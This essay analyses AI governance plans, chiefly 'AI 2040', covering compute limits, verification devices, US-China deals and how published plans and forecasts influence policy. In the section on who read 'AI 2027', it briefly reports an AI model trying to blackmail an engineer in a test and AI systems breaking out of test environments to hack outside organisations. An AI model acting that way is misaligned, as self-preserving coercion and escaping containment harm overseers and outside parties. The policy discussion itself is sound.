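The remedy would work only if governments detected cheating quickly, destroyed the data centres quickly, and were willing to do so. Davidson doubts their willingness most. If America cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China could expect to lose its own. Both countries would then fall back on older chips in storage, and China's computing power would drop from about half of America's to a tenth of it. They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, or the cheating side could soon rebuild. A Chinese leader might well decide to join the race instead.

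Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction automatically. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck most of the world's economy. People would also have to trust AI with that decision at a time when, according to the plan, they don't yet know whether they can trust it.

Davidson also suggests freezing the construction of data centres and chip factories at first, while letting software improve slowly. Governments could easily allow more construction later, but would find it very hard to tear down what companies had already built. The group prefers the opposite order because software leaks to secret projects and nobody can make people forget an algorithm. It also thinks that larger models are easier to make safe than more cleverly designed ones. Davidson says the group may be right, and he only leans towards starting with software.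 But his argument for keeping options open is fairly strong, because it doesn't require anyone to know yet which route is safer.

### Which parts would still help

Greenblatt has defended the plan by arguing that even partial implementation would help. Kokotajlo himself gave an exception, telling 80,000 Hours that following the first three principles without the fourth would create the problem that Davidson describes. So whether one part of the plan helps depends on which other parts are implemented with it, as well as on which assumption has failed.

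Nobody has tested the parts separately, but their likely value varies a lot:

| Part of the plan | The danger comes early | AI progress is slow | China refuses | The president is unwilling | Computing power stops tracking danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices that verify what data centres are doing | Little help unless they are ready | Small waste | Useful for domestic rules | Ready for a later president | Less useful |
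| A register of AI chips | Some help, since officials can start quickly | Small waste | Helps to enforce export controls | Companies could keep part of it | Less useful |
| Published AI research | Some help to outside researchers | Weakens the incentive to invent | Helps rivals catch up | Companies could publish some of it | Still useful |
| Limits on computing power for AI research | The most help, if the law already exists | Delays some benefits | Buys time, but may use up the lead | Needs a law, so unlikely | Easier to get round |
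| Data centres within a rival's reach | Too late | Very expensive | Harmful | Won't happen | Little help |

The verification devices are the part of the plan most likely to remain useful if its assumptions are wrong. 80,000 Hours estimates that they would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre. If treaty talks fail, an American regulator could use them to check how much computing power a company uses for research, and if the current president isn't interested, engineers can still finish them for the next one. They would be much less useful if a small computer could one day train a dangerous model, because inspectors can't watch every small computer. Some other preparation is less flexible. In its suggestions for further work, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post notes that many of the research tasks matter only in a world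 like the one the plan describes.

Transparency is less robust than it looks. A member of the group told a commenter on the response to Krier that total research transparency isn't essential to the plan, since looser versions would fit as well. But Kokotajlo relies on published research, along with the slowdown, to let other companies catch up, so a looser version would also weaken the third principle. If China refused a deal and the race went on, full publication would give it American algorithms. Reports to regulators and protection for whistleblowers would do less to spread AI, but they would be useful in nearly every case, with little downside.

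The plan gives the least attention to the possibility that AI progress will be slow. Commenters at Astral Codex Ten asked how the plan should change with the rate of progress, and Alexander writes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he was wrong about everything "and none of this really matters one way or the other." That is too generous to the plan, because some of its measures would matter even then. A ceiling on AI capability would do almost no harm if no company came near it, but compulsory publication and foreign data centres would cost money from the first year. The group accepts that publishing research would reduce the incentive to invent new algorithms and calls this a feature, but the reduced incentive would be a loss if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

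Limits on computing power for research would be cheaper in that case, because companies could use the same chips to serve customers. They are also the quickest way to respond if the danger comes early, and Kokotajlo has moved towards supporting them since July. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that the leading companies spend around half their computing power on AI research, and that cutting this to about 10% would significantly slow the race. A company might evade such a limit by claiming that its research computing was serving customers, so a regulator would need the verification devices as well.

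The limits also don't stop computing power from accumulating. Davidson's objection would still apply to a government that adopted them without the fourth principle, and the longer the limits lasted, the faster a later race could be. The government could reduce that risk by also restricting the growth of data centres until it had a credible way to shut them down. This restriction would be expensive if AI progress turned out to be slow, but the government could lift it.

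## How a published plan can change what happens

A plan can affect events even if no government adopts any part of it, because some people act differently after reading it. This can happen even if the plan's forecasts are wrong, because investors, voters and generals act on what they believe, whether or not it is true.

### Predictions that make themselves true or false

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it isn't. Depositors queue to take out their money, others see the queue and join it, and the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but makes people act in ways that make it true. He also described two nations that are convinced they will go to war. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the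 expectation helps to cause the war.

A self-defeating prophecy, the opposite of a self-fulfilling one, fails because people respond to it. Merton mentioned the idea only in a footnote, where he called it a suicidal prophecy. If a radio station forecasts a traffic jam on a bridge and enough drivers take the tunnel instead, there is no jam. People who publish warnings about AI usually hope for this result, but a warning that works may look like a mistake afterwards.

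Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, set out a stricter test. A prophecy is self-fulfilling only if someone acts on a belief and the action makes it true, a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened. In a bank run, for example, depositors may think they merely noticed that the bank was in trouble, when their withdrawals caused it. It is hard to show that a case meets this test, because some banks really are insolvent and some enemies really are aggressive.

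Biggs doubts that one of Merton's own examples is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Merton thought that white Americans gave black Americans poor schools because they believed black Americans were less intelligent, and that the results then seemed to confirm the belief. Biggs suspects that the belief was largely an excuse for hatred and fear, so changing it might not have changed the schools. Similarly, officials who quote a forecast may be using it to justify something they had already decided to do, rather than acting on it.

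### A forecast that chip makers worked to meet

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. From the early 1990s, American chip companies turned the trend into a shared schedule, the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Companies from Asia and Europe joined at the end of the decade, and the last international edition came out in 2016.

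The roadmap set out how small a chip's features would have to be by each date, and which problems engineers still had to solve. A chip factory needs lenses, chemicals and testing machines from many suppliers, and each of these products can take years to develop. A lens maker loses money if its lenses are ready years before the rest of the equipment, and if the lenses are late, it loses customers. With a common schedule, each supplier could invest assuming the others would be ready at about the same time.

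The companies knew they were helping to make the forecast true, so it wasn't a self-fulfilling prophecy under Biggs's definition. It was closer to the rule that British drivers keep to the left. That makes it a better model for governance plans, because it worked without fooling anyone.

The semiconductor industry's roadmap was often wrong. Some companies treated its dates as targets to beat, and in the late 1990s the industry began releasing a new generation of chips about every two years instead of every three. The 2001 edition projected that chips would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but most ran at three or four because faster ones overheat. Companies could bring a date forward by agreeing on it only when physical limits such as heat allowed.

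Nobody knows how much of the progress was due to the roadmap. Moore's trend had already held for over 25 years, although companies had been using his forecast as a target for much of that time. Nearly every company also gained by keeping to the roadmap's schedule, whereas a company that breaks an agreed pause in AI development may get ahead of its rivals. A roadmap therefore seems less suited to the pause itself than to verification devices, which chip makers, data centre builders and inspectors would all need at the same time.

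### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to build perhaps 500 long-range nuclear missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviets had hardly any such missiles. In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four.

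By then Kennedy had already sped up America's own missile programmes. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, and the Soviet Union had caught up by about the end of the decade. The prediction of hundreds of Soviet missiles came true several years late, and the American response to it may be one reason the Soviet Union built them.

The false belief explains only part of what happened. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), Desmond Ball attributed the size of the American force largely to bargaining between the White House, the armed forces and Congress. The administration settled on 1,000 Minutemen well after it knew there was no gap. Perhaps the forecast mattered most at the start, when it made a large build-up politically hard to avoid.

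The forecast had this much influence despite being wrong because, for several years, Americans had no good way to check it. The Soviet Union also had a reason to exaggerate its strength, and many Americans had something to gain from the alarm. The same conditions could apply to a claim that China is secretly close to superintelligence. Officials can test the models that Chinese companies publish, but a secret project would be much harder to assess.

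### Somewhere to meet

A plan can also help people who want to agree but don't know what to agree on. The economist Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) asked people to imagine meeting a stranger in New York City without an arranged time or place. In a small sample from around New Haven, Connecticut, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Writers now call such an answer a focal point, meaning an option that stands out enough for each person to expect the others to choose it.

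Another of Schelling's puzzles suggests how a proposal can outlast the reason for making it. Two players win prizes if they pick the same letter out of five, but each letter is worth different amounts to them. One player suggests R, her best letter, just before the organiser forbids any more talking. Schelling argued that both should now choose R, and that she would have no reason to switch even if the organiser then swapped the two players' prizes. R would still be the only letter anyone had mentioned, though it might no longer be her best.

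He thought something similar happens when negotiators can talk. They often accept a mediator's proposal out of resignation rather than because it is fair. When an official report on the facts helps them agree, he thought, it does so by giving them a specific suggestion. If American and Chinese officials had a week to agree on which data centres to inspect, they might well start from a published list, even if the plan it came from had every date wrong.

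A published plan can become a focal point for agreement only if both sides know the plan, know that the other side knows it, and prefer an imperfect agreement to none. The plan also has to stand out. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads, and asked where they would go to meet a partner. The 11 who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. If a dozen AI plans are equally well known, none will be much help as a focal point.

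*AI 2040* is 90 pages long, and Zvi expects people to remember it as about five points: slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor computing power, make data centres easy to destroy, and expect fast change anyway. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the plan's prescription as "slow everything down". Two of the plan's four principles, published research and wide diffusion of AI, are missing from Zvi's list.

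The experimental evidence on bargaining is mixed. The American Economic Association describes a game in which pairs of players had 90 seconds to divide some disks. In many pairs, both players claimed the most valuable disk until one gave way at the last moment. But in one layout, a player with a purely psychological advantage earned 10% more on average over 72 matches.

The threshold of 10^26 training operations may already be a focal point in AI policy. It has outlasted the executive order that introduced it and persisted despite doubts about whether it tracks danger. Schelling thought that negotiators tend to settle on round numbers and precedents, and the threshold is a round number with a precedent.

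### Proposals that wait for a crisis

The economist Milton Friedman thought that only a crisis, real or perceived, brings about real change. When one comes, he wrote in a 1982 preface, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around" (reprinted in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises*, 2023). He saw his job as keeping alternatives available until politicians needed them. FEE, a free-market institute, explains Friedman's own influence the same way. He had spent years developing and promoting his policies before inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s and discredited the existing ones. This explanation is plausible, but the institute admires Friedman, and its account shows only that his ideas came before the change.

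The political scientist John Kingdon explained such moments in more detail in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people in and around the American government. He argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop mostly on their own. When all three come together, a policy window opens, usually briefly. Supporters of a proposal often attach it to whatever problem is getting attention. For example, supporters of federal money for public transport promoted it first as a cure for traffic jams, then as a way to reduce pollution, and later as a way to save energy.

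A proposal can therefore survive the failure of its original premise if its supporters find it another purpose. After a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, legislators might pass an inspection scheme designed for superintelligence. The scheme would have to be nearly ready for use, and someone with access to those legislators would have to be promoting it at the time. But it wouldn't have to suit the new problem, because frightened legislators may take whatever is available. Naomi Klein's *The Shock Doctrine* (2007) accuses Friedman's followers of using crises to impose policies that voters would otherwise have rejected. An AI plan that gives a president emergency powers could be abused in the same way.

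In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040* in Friedman's spirit. Kokotajlo also described the plan to him as a floor, so that when a politician proposes something like a ban on data centres, people can ask whether it leads anywhere as good. He told Axios that it was worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. But the plan wasn't ready in Kingdon's sense when it came out, since a reader who wanted to support it had to ask whether there was a bill they could mention to their representatives.

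According to Zvi, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested that people who disagree about the speed of AI could agree now on crisis triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them all more open to a slowdown. Sceptics could accept the triggers because they expect never to reach them, and people who fear AI because they expect to reach them soon. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have often rushed past supposed red lines. Still, it would let people who share almost no premises reach an agreement.

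### From a vetoed bill to a law

The best-documented case of a failed AI proposal shaping a later law comes from California. In 2024, the legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could miss dangerous smaller ones and give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of experts to help develop a better approach.

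The group's final report came out in June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill, but its recommendations included more openness from AI companies, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and outside checks. In July, Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, and said he was putting the report's recommendations into law. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

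| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but fewer employees qualify |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
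| Yearly outside audits | Required from 2026 | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Included | Dropped |

SB 53's opening section mentions the expert group, and both Wiener and Newsom credited its report. This is evidence that the report mattered, but it may have mattered more as political cover than as advice. Newsom had complained about the focus on large models, yet the law he signed kept the 10^26 threshold, and its heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue. The experts had favoured outside checks, and a draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. The main remaining duty was to publish a safety plan, which most leading companies already did.

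As a rough comparison, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which also called for safety plans and incident reports, a few days before the Californian experts published their final report. Some state would therefore probably have adopted these ideas without the report. But California's law, SB 53, then became something like a focal point in Schelling's sense. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had the RAISE Act changed to match it more closely and signed the bill that December.

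### Who read *AI 2027*

Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. He was speaking to Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* earlier that month, on 15 May (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Douthat asked Vance whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

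Some of Kokotajlo's supporters were pleased that a vice president would even consider a pause, while critics noticed how quickly he turned to China. Neither reaction shows that the scenario changed the vice president's mind. In February 2025, before the scenario came out, he had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future, and his worry about China fits that view. In July, at the launch of the administration's AI plan, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that America had to win the race and that the consequences of losing were "unthinkable" (Fortune, 2025).

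Members of Congress had also begun to discuss AI systems escaping human control. *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a House hearing at which one member played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a rogue AI army. Another, Neal Dunn, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model had tried to blackmail an engineer. Dunn's concern seems to have come from that test rather than from a scenario, but the two sources are easy to confuse because *AI 2027* had made similar warnings familiar a few months earlier.

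The calls in 2026 to slow AI down are just as hard to trace. The petition from 1,000 employees of AI companies came after *AI 2040*, but Kokotajlo didn't claim to have caused it when he spoke to Lawfare. His interviewer, Kevin Frazier, pointed out that in July, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. That could easily have worried employees more than a story did. The idea of slowing AI down was also older than either scenario. The Future of Life Institute, a charity, called for a six-month pause in an open letter in March 2023, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to new data centres in December 2025.

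The documented links are modest. Kokotajlo has spoken to a Senate subcommittee. Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he would assign the scenario to his students and have them test their own ideas in the same way. The scenarios have clearly helped their authors get heard, but nothing in this record shows that a legislator or an AI company proposed a slowdown because of them.

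### Whether plans about a race feed the race

Richard Ngo, who criticised *AI 2040* before it came out, worries that it will influence people in the wrong direction. He thinks plans built around a race between America and China make the race more likely, because they treat racing as the default and make trust look naive. He expects AI to cause so much trouble inside both countries that their leaders will want to be careful anyway. Republicans and Democrats would each fear what the other could do with it, and China's rulers would fear losing control of their own people. He argues that even at the height of the Cold War, America did not compete with the Soviet Union as hard as it could have, partly because domestic conflicts mattered more.

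Ngo compares this mistake to one he attributes to John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who reportedly wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could attack America. Ngo thinks von Neumann reasoned from abstract incentives and overlooked the practical obstacles that kept the two countries from war. The evidence about von Neumann comes largely from people who knew him. The comparison is also harsh, since *AI 2040* calls for a treaty. But it shares the assumption Ngo objects to, that neither country will trust the other to hold back.

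Ngo makes a similar point about the plan's political compromises. The plan describes very rapid change even during the slowdown, and its authors might reply that governments wouldn't accept anything slower. But opponents of a longer delay can now point to the plan and claim that even people who worry about AI want fast progress. Publishing a guess about what is politically possible could therefore help make it true.

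Thomas Larsen, who led the writing of *AI 2040*, replies that people in Washington already think and talk about AI as a race. Zvi, who dislikes the race framing himself, agrees that a plan has to acknowledge it or readers will dismiss the plan as unrealistic. The record supports them. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, well before either scenario, and the hearing with the *Matrix* clip was titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". A differently worded plan probably wouldn't have changed what these officials did, so by Biggs's test the plan isn't much to blame. Ngo also thinks that AI companies talk about China to justify what they want to do anyway. If so, correcting beliefs about China might not slow the companies down.

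Ngo's argument is stronger for decisions that governments haven't made yet. Zvi distinguishes today's policy, which lets American companies move at full speed while denying chips to China, from an all-out national race, which he doesn't think has begun. A vivid plan could matter more to officials who are still deciding whether to start that race. The missile gap is a warning for these officials, because many politicians believed in it even though President Eisenhower disputed it. Planners can start from what officials believe and still tell them how strong the evidence is that China is racing.

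### Finding evidence of influence

To show that a plan had influence, one can begin with documents. If a bill's first draft is older than the plan, its main idea came from somewhere else. Unusual details that appear in both the plan and the bill are better evidence than a shared general aim, such as slowing AI down, which many people support. For example, a bill that let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old would point towards the AI Futures Project, which has suggested that rule. A citation is weaker evidence, since officials often look for a report to support a decision they have already made.

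Participants can say what they would have done without the plan, as Holden Karnofsky did when he credited Anthropic's old safety policy with prompting the company's work on biological weapons risks. But people forget, and those who wrote or funded a plan tend to overrate it. Its opponents may be better witnesses. If an official who disliked a plan admits that it forced the department to change a draft, that is stronger evidence than praise from the people who wrote the plan.

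The best evidence of a plan's influence comes from comparing people it reached with people it didn't, but this is also the hardest evidence to get. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. A reminder letter is cheap and uncontroversial, so a plan to slow AI would probably persuade fewer people. Researchers could still brief a random half of America's state legislators on an AI plan and compare the bills the two halves sponsor over the next two years. They can't do the same with vice presidents, so for the largest decisions they will have to rely on documents and testimony.
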